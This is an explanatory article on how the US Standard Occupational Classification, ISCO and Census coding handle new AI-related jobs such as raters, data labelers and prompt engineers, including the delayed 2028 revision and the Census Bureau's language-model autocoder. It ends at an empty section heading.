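# Occupational classifications and new kinds of AI work

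## What is an occupational classification, and what counts as new AI work?

An occupational classification is an official list of occupations, each with a code and a definition, that statisticians use to sort workers. It defines who counts as a nurse or a welder, so that everyone counting them uses the same definition. The United States uses the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). The current version dates from 2018, and the next is due to take effect in 2028. Other countries have their own lists, many of which follow the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), produced by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency.

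Jobs that exist because of artificial intelligence often fit these lists badly. Rachael Sawyer, for example, began work in March 2024 as a "generalist rater". She is one of thousands of people who rate and moderate the output of Google's Gemini chatbot and AI search summaries through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company. She had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and some of the material was distressing. She told Varsha Bansal of the Guardian that neither the job title nor the description had mentioned content moderation. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced Bansal's article on his site (Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*).

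If a US government survey reaches someone with Sawyer's job, a coder (the clerk or program that assigns occupation codes) must pick a code for her. No occupation in the SOC is defined mainly by rating AI output, so the coder could reasonably classify her as an editor, a content moderator, a quality inspector or some kind of clerk.

### Sorting by the work performed

The federal government needs a single list of occupations because it has no single statistics office. Sixteen agencies and units exist mainly to collect data, and more than a hundred others also collect some. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that coordinates them, requires them all to use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) when they publish figures on occupations. This lets a wage figure from one survey and an age profile from another describe the same group of workers. According to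 *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics guide for people who want to propose changes, figures became comparable only with the 2000 version, because few agencies used the 1977 and 1980 editions. OMB designs the SOC only for statistics and does not consider the needs of officials who use its codes for regulation or taxes.

Coders classify workers by the work they perform. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), the notice that opened the current revision, distinguishes jobs from occupations. A job is the set of activities that one person performs, and it is often unique to that person. An occupation is a group of jobs that share certain defining tasks. For example, a "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse" is classified as a Registered Nurse, code 29-1141, and a "Public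 Defender" as a Lawyer.

Workers are generally classified by the work they perform, not by their job title or their employer's industry. Two people with the same title can be in different occupations if their duties differ, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* page. A payroll clerk at a trucking firm has the same occupation as one in a hospital, although they work in different industries, which have a separate classification. There are exceptions to the rule about work performed. Physician assistants, for instance, must have graduated from an accredited program. A rater's code depends on her work, which is reading text and judging it against guidelines, regardless of whether the product is Google's.

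Two further rules matter for AI work. If a job could fall under several occupations, the coder chooses the one that requires the most skill or, if the skills are about equal, the one that takes up most of the worker's time. If no named occupation fits, the coder uses a residual category, which has a code ending in 9 and a title ending in "All Other". Some people in these categories have vague or miscellaneous jobs, but the SOC's principles also allow for workers there who "perform a distinct set of work activities". A well-defined new occupation can remain in "All Other" for years.

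### The levels of the SOC, and its relatives

The SOC has four levels, and each digit of the six-digit code narrows the group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses animal scientists as an example.

| Level | Number of categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major group | 23 | 19-0000 Life, Physical, and Social Science Occupations |
| Minor group | 98 | 19-1000 Life Scientists |
| Broad occupation | 459 | 19-1010 Agricultural and Food Scientists |
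| Detailed occupation | 867 | 19-1011 Animal Scientists |

The first two digits give the major group, the third the minor group, the fourth and fifth the broad occupation, and the last the detailed occupation. Only detailed occupations have definitions, so a new kind of work can be identified separately when it gains a code at that level. Each definition starts with the duties that everyone in the occupation performs. Animal scientists, for instance, do research on farm animals, including how they breed, feed and grow. Some definitions also list duties that workers may perform and related occupations that are excluded. The entry for Survey Researchers, for example, excludes statisticians.

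A companion file, the SOC's job title index, lists titles that always lead to one particular code. "Pollster" leads to Survey Researchers.

Household surveys, such as the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey, and the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the unemployment rate, use a coarser version. The Census Bureau has kept its own occupation list since 1850, and its 2018 edition has 570 codes, each of which converts to an SOC code, according to the Census Bureau's *About Occupation*. On the American Community Survey, a person writes in a main occupation and then describes the "most important activities or duties". The form's examples are only a few words long, such as "entry-level plumber". The Census Bureau receives more than two million write-ins on industry and occupation every year. A program of statistical models and dictionaries codes what it can,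 and clerks in Jeffersonville, Indiana, code the rest using an index of over 33,000 occupation titles, according to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry and Occupation*.

This makes the rule about work performed harder to follow. Coders on business surveys, such as the yearly Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), can often ask the employer what a worker does. Coders on most household surveys cannot ask anyone and have only a title and a line of description, so in practice the title probably counts for more than the rule allows. If someone writes "generalist rater" and leaves the description nearly blank, the coder has little else to go on.

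O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of what workers do, includes all 867 SOC occupations and splits some of them further, for a total of 1,016 titles. Of these, 923 have their own data on tasks and skills. O*NET staff also maintain a list of 56,495 job titles and update it three times a year, far more often than OMB revises the SOC.

ISCO has a similar structure, with 10 major groups, 43 sub-major groups, 130 minor groups and 436 unit groups, according to the ILO's *International standard classification of occupations 2008 (ISCO-08)*. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) also sorts jobs by the type of work, but it arranges the groups by the level and specialization of the skills required. Doctors therefore fall under "Professionals" and medical technicians under "Technicians and associate professionals", while the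 SOC keeps both in one healthcare group. To place raters in ISCO, a statistician would therefore first have to decide whether rating is clerical work or something closer to professional judgment, and people in the industry disagree on that.

The ILO asks countries to collect data that they can convert to ISCO. *Revision of the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08)* (Badre, 2022), a presentation by an ILO statistician, describes ISCO as a model for national lists too. The SOC is a separate national system, so comparing American figures with foreign ones requires a conversion table between the SOC and ISCO.

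### Titles, tasks, skills and occupations

Much of the confusion over AI jobs comes from treating four different things as one. A job advertisement shows the difference. On November 1, 2026, Charan (2026), in *Generalist AI Trainer*, offered $100 an hour for contract work open to people in every country. "Generalist AI Trainer" is the job title, a label that the employer is free to choose. The tasks are the pieces of work: rating AI answers for accuracy and tone, comparing several answers to one question, writing questions that expose a model's mistakes, and checking claims against reliable sources. The skills are what a person needs in order to do those tasks, in this case excellent written English and patience with detailed guidelines. (The national classification published by the Maldives Ministry of Finance, which borrows its definitions of job and occupation from ISCO, defines skill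 in much the same way, as the ability to carry out a job's tasks and duties.)

The advertisement cannot give the job's occupation. An occupation is a set of jobs with very similar main tasks, so someone has to compare this job with others to assign it to one. The job board used its own rough system to file the post under "Writer/Editor".

Titles are the least stable of the four. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, advertised to journalists for "fact checkers", then began to change the title to "AI trainer" for the same work. A spokesperson told Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, that the new title would make clear that the work was not direct content moderation. A report by the Communications Workers of America, a union, quotes a "Search Quality Rater" at the contractor Telus and an "AI Writing Evaluator" at GlobalLogic, and the union calls both data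 workers. Counting by title would give several small occupations, but the SOC's rule would probably group them into one.

Changes in tasks are harder to notice. In October 2026, researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published a working paper on TaskNet, a process that turns workers' accounts of their days into task lists. From 2,726 reports, they found 79 tasks missing from the government's O*NET database, across six occupations, according to EconoTimes' _Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database_. The six occupations kept their names and codes. The missing tasks may have nothing to do with AI, but the finding suggests that a job can change a lot without a change in its classification.

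### Three kinds of AI work

Prompt engineering is writing and refining instructions so that an AI model gives useful output. It is mostly a skill, though it is sometimes a job title. In a job advertised on SimplyHired as "AI Quality Analyst", the worker makes up conversations of one to five turns for Google's Gemini, runs them, and judges whether the answers feel personal. Prompt writing is one task within that rating job.

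Job titles can also be misleading. In 2024 The Christian Science Monitor reported on contractors called prompt engineers who trained Google's chatbot. They earned about $41,000 a year on average, according to 11 of them, while a programmer on Google's own staff started at around $120,000. A statistician who relied on the word "engineer" would classify them with software developers, but their duties were much closer to Sawyer's. The case for a separate occupation rests on people whose whole job is to design prompts for a company's software. Such people may well exist, but there would need to be enough of them, and their work would need to differ from what developers already do.

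Data labeling is marking, rating, correcting or writing examples from which AI models learn. Employers also call it annotation or AI training. People do it as employees of contractors, as freelancers and as pieceworkers on online platforms. On one platform, Outlier, workers in several countries said their training and meeting hours were mostly unpaid, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Of the three kinds of work, data labeling comes closest to an occupation in the SOC's sense, because its main tasks are similar across employers. The doubtful cases involve specialists. A doctor who corrects a model's medical answers follows the same procedure as a generalist rater but uses quite different knowledge, so a classification that takes skill into account might reasonably separate the two.

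AI supervision means checking, correcting or directing the output and actions of AI systems. It is usually part of an existing job. A translator may spend part of the day correcting machine drafts, and a programmer may review more code than he writes. Under the SOC's rules, both keep their codes as long as the existing definitions still describe their work. Even a clerk who only oversaw AI agents would not clearly count as a supervisor, because the SOC uses that word for people who direct other workers. In most of the occupational groups from protective service to transportation, a supervisor gets a separate code only if supervising takes up 80 percent or more of the job, and the SOC has no equivalent threshold for time spent supervising machines.

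### Miscounted and uncounted

In September 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, argued that jobs emerging from new technologies can be hard to capture in standard data (*Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*). Two separate failures can cause this problem.

The government can count a worker but give her an uninformative code. Employment totals and pay averages then include her, but her category also holds thousands of people who do something else, and no one can later tell her apart from them. Even a precise code may not help in the public files of individual survey answers, because the Census Bureau merges any occupation that represents fewer than 10,000 people nationwide with a similar one.

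In the other case, nobody counts the worker, or at least not for this work. Business surveys leave out the self-employed, which would include a contractor who answered Charan's advertisement. Household surveys cover the self-employed, but the American Community Survey codes only the job with the most hours. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes full-time workers who train AI models in their off hours. The survey would code an accountant who rates chatbot answers in the evening only as an accountant. A new SOC code for data labelers would move the first kind of worker out of her residual category, but it wouldn't change how the accountant is coded.

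## How does a new occupation get its own code?

A code for data labelers could come only with a revision of the whole SOC. Between revisions, the committee that maintains the list can clarify definitions, add titles to the job title index and decide which existing code should cover a new kind of job, according to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) notice *2010 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2009). OMB first issued the SOC in 1977 and revised it in 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018. It intends to consider a revision every ten years from 2028.

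Each revision adds few codes. The number of detailed occupations rose by 19 in the 2010 version and by 27 in the 2018 version. These are net figures, because the committee also merges and drops occupations. The 2010 revision left the coverage of about four in five detailed occupations essentially unchanged. Anyone who proposes an AI occupation is therefore asking for a fairly rare kind of change.

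### The committee and the notices

The SOC Policy Committee handles most of the process for adding a code. OMB set it up in 2005, and 18 federal agencies and components now have representatives on it, including the Census Bureau, the Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics chairs and staffs the committee. The committee sends its recommendations to the Chief Statistician at OMB, and OMB makes the final decisions.

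During a revision, OMB publishes three notices in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. In the first, it invites the public to propose new occupations and correct old ones. The committee reads the replies, does its own research among businesses, unions, professional associations and academics, and writes a draft. OMB publishes the draft for comment in the second notice. The committee then makes final changes, and OMB announces the final list of codes and titles in the third. Because the committee does its own research, it could propose an AI occupation that nobody outside the government had asked for.

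According to OMB, planning for the 2010 revision began in 2005, and a call for comments on May 16, 2006, drew hundreds of responses. The committee divided the occupations among six work groups, considered their recommendations, and made its decisions by consensus. The draft was published on May 22, 2008, and more than 1,200 people and organizations commented on it. OMB announced its final decisions on January 21, 2009, and agencies used the new codes for data from 2010 onward.

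The draft changed a good deal in its last eight months. Solar photovoltaic installers and wind turbine service technicians gained their codes after the draft came out, and the committee dropped a code it had proposed for "Web Technicians". An AI occupation could likewise be added or dropped after the next draft comes out.

### What the committee looks for

OMB asks people proposing a new occupation to address three of the SOC's ten classification principles in particular. These concern the work itself, surveys' ability to count the people who do it, and the continuity of the figures over time.

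The work has to differ enough from what existing occupations cover. Education and training sometimes matter, but the committee mainly compares duties. Data scientists met this requirement in the 2018 revision. According to the definition reproduced in *OMB call for input on Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) revisions* (Pierson, 2024), they turn raw data into useful information with programming languages and visualization software, and they apply methods such as machine learning to large datasets. The definition excludes statisticians, who apply mathematical or statistical theory to numerical data for much the same purpose. So the committee has been willing to separate two occupations by their methods and tools, even where their purposes overlap.

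That precedent helps the case for data labelers. Editors and raters both judge text, but raters apply a client's guidelines to produce data for a model. Prompt engineers have a weaker case because their work overlaps with that of software developers. The case for AI supervision is weaker still, since the committee could add it as a duty to existing definitions, such as the one for translators. OMB invites such changes too, asking whether existing definitions are accurate and up to date.

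The second requirement is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau, the two agencies with economy-wide surveys, can collect and publish data on the occupation. The committee sets no minimum size. The Office of Management and Budget explained in its 2024 call for comments that a small occupation concentrated in a few industries or places may be easier to survey than a larger one spread across the economy. This probably favors raters employed by a few large contractors over prompt engineers who work one or two to a company.

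Freelancers are harder to count because they appear only in household surveys, so coders must recognize a mainly freelance occupation from the few words people write on the form. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in its guide for proposers that household surveys may be unable to handle complex definitions or fine distinctions. Many data labelers are freelancers, so their occupation may have to meet this stricter standard. A person who writes "AI trainer" could be rating chatbot answers, teaching office staff to use a chatbot, or building the model itself.

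Finally, the committee tries to keep data series unbroken. OMB added this principle with the 2018 version, and it now wants new occupations to be easy to match to the 2018 codes. Reclassifying an occupation can change employment figures even when no one changes jobs. The 2018 version moved personal care aides, nearly two and a half million workers, from the personal care group to the healthcare support group. Chmura, a company that sells labor market data, told its customers that they might notice the effect if they tracked employment in the large groups over time.

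This principle might have been an obstacle for solar installers. Before 2010, coders put them in several occupations, including heating and air conditioning mechanics and a residual category for repair workers, so nobody could separate them out in the old figures and extend the new series backward. Data labelers would have the same problem if coders now spread them over several codes. However, the principle applies only "to the extent possible", so it makes a new code harder to get without ruling it out.

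### The evidence a proposer supplies

OMB lists eleven kinds of information it would like from commenters, the most important of which is a description of the work. Proposers should separate the duties that everyone in the occupation performs, which would go into the first sentence of the definition, from duties that are common but not universal. They should also explain how the occupation differs from similar ones and which existing definitions would have to change.

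The other information OMB requests helps the committee understand the occupation and judge whether surveys could find it. OMB asks which job titles workers use, whether other occupations use them too, how many workers there are, how fast that number is likely to grow, and which industries employ them. It also asks about education, licenses, tools, and any professional association or union, and whether the occupation belongs with science and technology jobs. An occupation can get its own code without requiring a degree or a license, and the committee uses such information only where it helps.

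A proposal for data labelers could describe their duties well, because these are similar across employers, and the Communications Workers of America has already documented some of the workers and their titles. Titles would be harder to list, because employers change them and use several for the same work. The number of workers would be the hardest item to provide. Official surveys can't count these workers without a code for them, which makes it harder to show that a code is needed. A proposer would have to estimate the number from company statements, platform figures and private research, and cite each source. There is no minimum size for a new occupation, which helps somewhat, but the committee still needs some reason to think that a survey would find enough workers.

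OMB says that neither the number of comments on a topic nor the perceived importance of the workers will affect the committee's recommendation. Organizations still run campaigns. ANCOR's *The State of America's Direct Support Workforce Crisis 2026* reports that more than 1,400 people used the association's website to ask for a separate code for direct support professionals, who assist people with disabilities.

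Congress has had more influence, at least on the agenda. OMB told the committee to look at care workers and the people who answer 911 calls because Congress had raised both since the 2018 version came out. A bill in the current Congress would require OMB to consider a code for direct support professionals at the next revision. AI work was not among the topics OMB named in 2024, but OMB did invite proposals for any new occupation that changes in technology, the economy or business practices might justify, so people could have proposed codes for data labelers or prompt engineers.

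### The 2028 revision

The committee began work on the next version in December 2023. OMB published the call for comments on June 12, 2024, in docket BLS-2024-0001, and the comment period closed on August 12. OMB planned to complete the revision by the beginning of 2027, although the same notice also allowed for completion at any time that year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics aimed for spring 2027. Agencies are to use the new codes for data from 2028.

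OMB chose 2028 because the North American Industry Classification System, the separate list that sorts employers by industry, changes in 2027. Surveys that use both lists can then adopt the new versions at the same time. The year 2028 also begins a new five-year set of American Community Survey data.

| Step | 2010 version | 2018 version | 2028 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning begins | 2005 | About 2012 | December 2023 |
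| Call for comments | May 16, 2006 | May 22, 2014 | June 12, 2024 |
| Draft | May 22, 2008 | July 22, 2016 | No sign of it by early December 2026 |
| Final decisions | January 21, 2009 | November 2017 | Planned for 2027 |
| First year of use | 2010 | 2018 | 2028 |

The draft is late by past standards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025) reported that the committee was still reviewing the comments and doing its own research in September 2025. In early 2026, the schedule in the Bureau's *2028 SOC Revision* gave the draft's date as "TBD". On July 24, 2026, U.S. Representatives Fitzpatrick and Torres (2026) wrote to OMB's director about 911 call takers. They cited only the 2024 call for comments and asked for an updated timeline, so the draft had very likely not appeared by then. OMB does not seem to have published it since.

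The draft took 24 months to appear in the 2010 revision and 26 months in the 2018 revision, when the call went out in May 2014 and the Office of Management and Budget (2016) published the draft in July 2016. By early December 2026, almost 30 months had passed since the latest call, and the spring 2027 target now looks very hard to meet. OMB took eight months to get from draft to final decisions in 2008 and 2009, and about sixteen in 2016 and 2017. If the draft came out in January 2027, final decisions would come in September 2027 at the faster pace or in May 2028 at the slower one, which is after agencies were due to start using the codes.

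OMB has not published a draft, so it has neither proposed nor rejected an occupation for AI work. It is unclear whether anyone formally asked for one. Organizations that publicized their comments mostly had other concerns. On the last day of the comment period, the American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2024) asked for a new occupation for education researchers. Pierson had asked statisticians for suggestions about the entries for statisticians and data scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications* includes large language model engineers among the jobs that the SOC omits or describes in too little detail. Those engineers build systems around the models behind chatbots, which is a different job from rating the models' output. The comments may include a request for an occupation for data labelers,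 but if so, it has attracted little notice. People will have another chance to ask for one when the draft comes out.

Another federal office has already recognized prompt engineers, but for apprenticeship training. On August 19, 2024, a week after the SOC comment period closed, the head of the Department of Labor's Office of Apprenticeship (2024) approved "Prompt Engineer" for the list of occupations in which the office recognizes apprenticeships. A member of the office's staff had submitted the occupation on behalf of an organization called Safal. The office attached a suggested schedule of work and an outline of instruction, similar to the material on duties and training that the SOC committee wants. But no survey uses the apprenticeship list to count workers, and the approval does not create an SOC code.

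### From a code to a published figure

If a code takes effect in 2028, there will be no figures for it that year, because each agency has to adopt the new list in its own survey, and agencies do this at different speeds. After the last revision, the American Community Survey used the new codes for its 2018 data, while the Current Population Survey switched in January 2020.

The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, the employer survey most people would consult for an occupation's size and pay, take longer to switch to new codes because each yearly estimate combines three years of employers' answers. In the first years after a changeover, some of those answers use the old codes. The 2010 SOC had no entry for data scientists, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not identify them in an employer's answer from 2017.

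The Bureau solved this by publishing temporary "hybrid" codes for two years, each broad enough to fit both lists. Data scientists had their own SOC code, 15-2051, but the Bureau combined them with a residual category under 15-2098, "Data Scientists and Mathematical Science Occupations, All Other". The average pay published for data scientists in those years therefore included workers from the residual category. Project management specialists, who also gained a code in 2018, were combined with miscellaneous business specialists for the same two years.

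Some occupations with their own SOC code still don't get separate figures. The SOC has one code for substance abuse counselors and another for mental health counselors, but the employer survey combined them under a code of its own, according to Chmura. Household surveys combine even more occupations because they use the Census Bureau's shorter list. The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to measure unemployment, still groups data scientists under "Other mathematical science occupations". Even if data labelers gained an SOC code, they might never get separate figures in that survey.

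### How long it took for data scientists

DJ Patil and Jeff Hammerbacher, who ran data teams at LinkedIn and Facebook, usually get the credit for making "data scientist" a job title in 2008. Other people had used the phrase earlier, but 2008 is when the title began to spread. That was too late for the 2010 SOC, because OMB had already published the draft in May 2008, and it announced its final decisions the following January.

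The next opportunity came in May 2014, when OMB called for comments on the 2018 version. By then the title "data scientist" was about six years old and well known in the technology industry. OMB adopted the code in November 2017, and it took effect in 2018. After two years of hybrid codes, the first estimate for data scientists alone was for May 2021, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in March 2022. It took roughly ten years from when the title began to spread for it to get a code, and another four for a figure to be published.

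If a title that first appeared in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, took as long as "data scientist", its first separate figure would come out in 2036. That date doesn't fit OMB's schedule, because OMB plans to adopt new codes in 2028 and then not again until 2038. The table gives both possibilities, assuming the Bureau of Labor Statistics handles the next changeovers as it did the last one.

| Stage | Data scientist | 2022 title, coded in 2028 | 2022 title, coded in 2038 |
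|---|---|---|---|
| Title appears | 2008 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Call for comments | 2014 | 2024 | About 2034 |
| Code takes effect | 2018 | 2028 | 2038 |
| Year of first separate estimate | 2021 | 2031 | 2041 |
| Publication of that estimate | 2022 | 2032 | 2042 |
| Years from title to published figure | 14 | 10 | 20 |

The new title has to move faster than "data scientist" did to reach the ten-year result. It was only about two years old when OMB called for comments in June 2024, whereas "data scientist" was six years old at the same stage in 2014. Proposers had two months to document the new title's duties and estimate how many people did the work. If the title also needed six years to become established, it would be ready for a proposal in 2028, when OMB expects the new list to be in use, and would have to wait for the following round. Twenty years would then be the closer parallel to the data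 scientist case, although the committee could act sooner because AI work has grown so quickly.

A kind of work that appeared soon after one revision and faded before the next would never get a code. This could happen to prompt engineering as a separate job if developers and office workers absorb the skill. For data labelers, the ten-year cycle explains only part of the delay. Search companies were paying people to rate results well before the 2018 revision, and the SOC still has no occupation defined mainly by that work. The next revision could also leave labelers without a code unless the committee decides that their work is distinct and that a survey can find them.

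## Where are prompt engineers, data labelers and AI supervisors counted today?

Until OMB finishes the next revision, occupational coders have to fit every worker into the 2018 codes. They probably put most prompt engineers with software developers or in a residual category for computer jobs. They probably put most data labelers somewhere in office and administrative support, although the government does not seem to have specified a code for them. People who supervise AI as part of a job they already had keep their existing code.

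### How an answer becomes a code

*Implementing the 2018 Standard Occupational Classification System into Census Surveys* (Laughlin, Beckhusen and colleagues, 2019) gives an easy example, in which a person writes "Web designer" as their occupation and "Develop websites" as their main duty. The Census Bureau's job title index lists "web designer" under Census code 1032, Web and Digital Interface Designers, so the Bureau counts the person in that occupation. "Digital designer" and "web content specialist" have the same code.

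Until 2012, clerks reviewed every answer to the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau then introduced a program that compared answers with phrases from past coding and sent each one to a clerk unless it rated a code more than 88 percent likely to be right. In late 2025, according to *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026), the Bureau switched to a program built on Llama, Meta's open language model. The new program reads the occupation, the duties and the employer's name together. It codes both industry and occupation for 52 percent of cases, up from 28 percent, and clerks code the rest.

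The team trained the program on answers that clerks had coded in 2024, and it can choose only from the existing codes. Beckhusen and colleagues say it has trouble with new or emerging terms. Contractors also tried a search program that staff could have updated with new terms without retraining, but chose the trained model for production.

Suppose someone writes "AI trainer". A clerk reads the answer and consults the index only if the program's confidence is below a cutoff. It might be above the cutoff because most people who wrote "trainer" in 2024 taught office staff, and then no clerk would see the answer. The team set the cutoff so that about 6 percent of the automatic codes would be wrong, the highest error rate the Bureau allows its clerks. That 6 percent is an average over all answers, and the error rate for new kinds of work is probably higher.

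If a person leaves the occupation question blank, the Census Bureau copies the occupation code of a "similar" respondent, chosen by age, sex, education, income and a few other characteristics. A rater who skipped the question could therefore be counted as a teacher.

In the yearly employer survey (OEWS), by contrast, employers report on their own staff. The survey samples about 1.1 million workplaces over three years, and roughly two-thirds of them respond. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the mix of occupations at every other workplace in the country, usually from ten respondents that resemble it in industry, location, ownership and size (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). This works well for dentists' offices, but it could work badly for data labeling if a few contractors employ most of the staff, because the ten substitutes for a contractor that did not respond might employ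 no labelers at all. The Bureau reduces this risk by sampling large employers more heavily.

### Prompt engineers

*Noise Is Signal* (Rawat, 2026) reports that a search for "prompt engineer" on O*NET's public website on June 16, 2026 returned 20 results, none of which described the job. The first was "Entertainers and Performers, Sports and Related Workers, All Other". The results also included aerospace, mechanical and civil engineers, presumably because the search matched the word "engineer". The closest category Rawat found by title was Computer Occupations, All Other, which the paper gives as 15-1299.99. Its skill overlap with prompt engineering was 0.18.

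That number is a Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of items they share by the number of different items across both. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. If two occupations have ten skills each and share three, there are 17 different skills in all, and the index is 3/17, or about 0.18. Rawat's list for prompt engineers came from 118 job advertisements.

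The source of the other list is unclear, because O*NET OnLine's *Computer Occupations, All Other* gives the code as 15-1299.00, and O*NET publishes no skill data for "All Other" titles. The index also depends on wording, since "Python" and "programming" count as different skills. Rawat concedes that the catch-all category makes any technology job look missing from O*NET, even one that partly fits an existing code. The search shows that O*NET had no good entry for prompt engineers in June 2026. The 0.18 score adds little to that finding and doesn't help a coder classify prompt engineers.

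A coder would first consider Software Developers, since the residual category is only for jobs that no named occupation fits. Someone who writes both prompts and the code around them belongs under Software Developers, and the rule that a job goes to the occupation requiring the most skill would settle most doubtful cases. Someone who only writes and tests instructions in plain English is a stronger candidate for the residual category. An employer that calls all its technical staff software engineers would probably report both workers as developers.

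In May 2025 employers had 435,370 workers in the residual category, about 9 percent of everyone in computer occupations and roughly one for every four software developers. O*NET divides the category into nine named occupations and a remainder. According to O*NET OnLine's *Industries*, the nine include web administrators, penetration testers (who attack computer systems to find weaknesses), digital forensics analysts, blockchain engineers and information technology project managers, but the employer survey publishes one figure for all of them. Government employs 22 percent of the category, so its total can change with public budgets while private companies' demand for prompt engineers stays the same.

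Household surveys give a much higher count than the employer survey. *Computer occupations, all other*, a page on Data USA, which repackages government data, puts the category at 839,373 people in 2024, up from 716,858 in 2018. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, but that probably explains little of the gap, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections include them and still give only 472,000 for 2024. Vague answers are a likelier cause, since a coder who reads only "IT" and "computer work" has no reason to choose any named occupation.

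A new job has to grow a great deal before it shows up in a category this large. If the household figure included 10,000 prompt engineers and their number doubled in a year, the total would rise by a little over 1 percent. That increase would be well within the margin of error, which is about 22,000 people when Data USA's margins for men and women are combined.

Coders who relied on the title could also include raters like the "prompt engineers" whom The Christian Science Monitor described. They earn about $41,000 a year, a third of the residual category's mean pay of $122,230.

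### Data labelers

Data Entry Keyers (43-9021) is the code whose name sounds closest to data labeling. O*NET OnLine's *Data Entry Keyers* defines them as people who operate a data entry device, such as a keyboard, and who may verify data. Reported job titles include "Data Entry Clerk", "Data Transcriber" and "Records Clerk", and none of the sample titles mentions labeling, annotation or AI.

The code fits some labelers better than others. A worker who tags thousands of street photos as "bus" or "bicycle" is adding entries to a database under fixed rules, which is fairly close to data entry. Rachael Sawyer's work at GlobalLogic fits less well, because keyers mostly transfer existing information, while a rater has to decide whether an answer is accurate, safe or well written. A coder who rejected data entry for her might choose Proofreaders and Copy Markers, or the catch-all Office and Administrative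 Support Workers, All Other (43-9199). Each of these choices is defensible, and two coders could easily disagree.

ISCO-08, the international classification, has the same problem. Data labelers could fit in its group for data entry clerks (4132) or its group for coding, proofreading and related clerks (4413), who convert information into codes and correct proofs. The coding group is arguably the better match, since labelers also sort material into set categories, but neither definition mentions AI training data. If one country reported labelers under 4132 and another under 4413, both would be following ISCO reasonably, but their figures would not be comparable.

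The residual category for clerical workers grew sharply in the 2024 American Community Survey, but this is poor evidence of an increase in data labelers because the growth was probably an accident of coding. According to the Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers, All*, a planned change in coding procedures put answers there that had previously gone to several occupations. The Bureau has adjusted the procedures, but the problem lasted into the first months of the 2025 data. It may also affect later years, because the new coding program was trained on answers that clerks coded in 2024. The Bureau added some cases from 2023 and some "problematic" cases to the training data, which may have corrected for it.

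The government could gather labelers under one existing code without waiting for a revision, much as it did for data scientists. The Census Bureau's *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations* describes how staff added data science titles to the index for the 2020 data. Coders then assigned to one code the answers they had been spreading across many, and the published estimate for Other Mathematical Science Occupations changed noticeably. Staff add titles that people often report on surveys, so "AI trainer" or "data annotator" could get an entry if enough people write it on the forms.

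The SOC's own job title index is stricter because each title must lead to only one code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification* page gives "criminal law professor" as a title that qualifies and "painter" as one that doesn't, since a painter could be an artist, a house painter or the operator of a coating machine. "AI trainer" would fail for the same reason, but "search quality rater" might pass. Anyone can propose a title by email, with evidence about the work, and the SOC Policy Committee considers requests every quarter. If "search quality rater" were accepted, the raters would be grouped under one code, though they would still share it with other workers.

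A labeler who is also a doctor or lawyer is harder to classify. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles*, licensed and unlicensed people who do the same work get the same code unless a definition requires otherwise. A lawyer and a law student who check the same chatbot answers about contracts should therefore get the same code, and the lawyer's license does not make the checking legal practice. If coders did separate such specialists from generalist raters by skill, they might put them in a residual category for legal or healthcare work.

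A doctor who rates medical answers full time may well write "physician" on the form, though, and a program or clerk with little other information would probably code her as one. A hospital doctor who treats patients and also checks an AI system's diagnoses is a physician under the rules too, because a job that spans two occupations is classified under the more skilled one. People doing the same checking work could therefore be counted as doctors, healthcare workers not elsewhere listed, or clerks.

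### People who supervise AI

A programmer who now mostly reviews AI-written code still fits the SOC's definition of computer programmers, who create, modify and test code, because correcting an AI system's draft counts as modifying and testing. Software developers still design applications when an AI system writes the first version. A reviewer who only runs tests might belong with the 186,740 software quality assurance analysts and testers, but most reviewers also decide what the software should do, so the rule about skill would keep them with the developers.

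The classification of people who supervise AI agents would not change if the government began to treat agents as workers. In the major groups from business to healthcare practitioners, which include computer occupations, the SOC classifies supervisors with the people they supervise. A developer who directs ten human developers usually has the same code as they do, so a developer who directs ten agents would too. A customer service representative who takes over calls that a chatbot can't handle does not become an office supervisor either.

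Management is the only group into which AI supervisors might have a case for being reclassified. The SOC puts people there if they mainly plan and direct resources, and someone who spends the whole week assigning work to AI systems and controlling the systems' budget might argue that they do this. A coder would probably also want evidence that the person ran a department or business function. No SOC definition settles the question.

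The published tables cannot show how much of this is going on. The survey reports the number of software developers (1,687,890 in May 2025) and their pay, but not how they divide their time. Some of the answers behind the estimate were collected as early as November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### AI titles in O*NET

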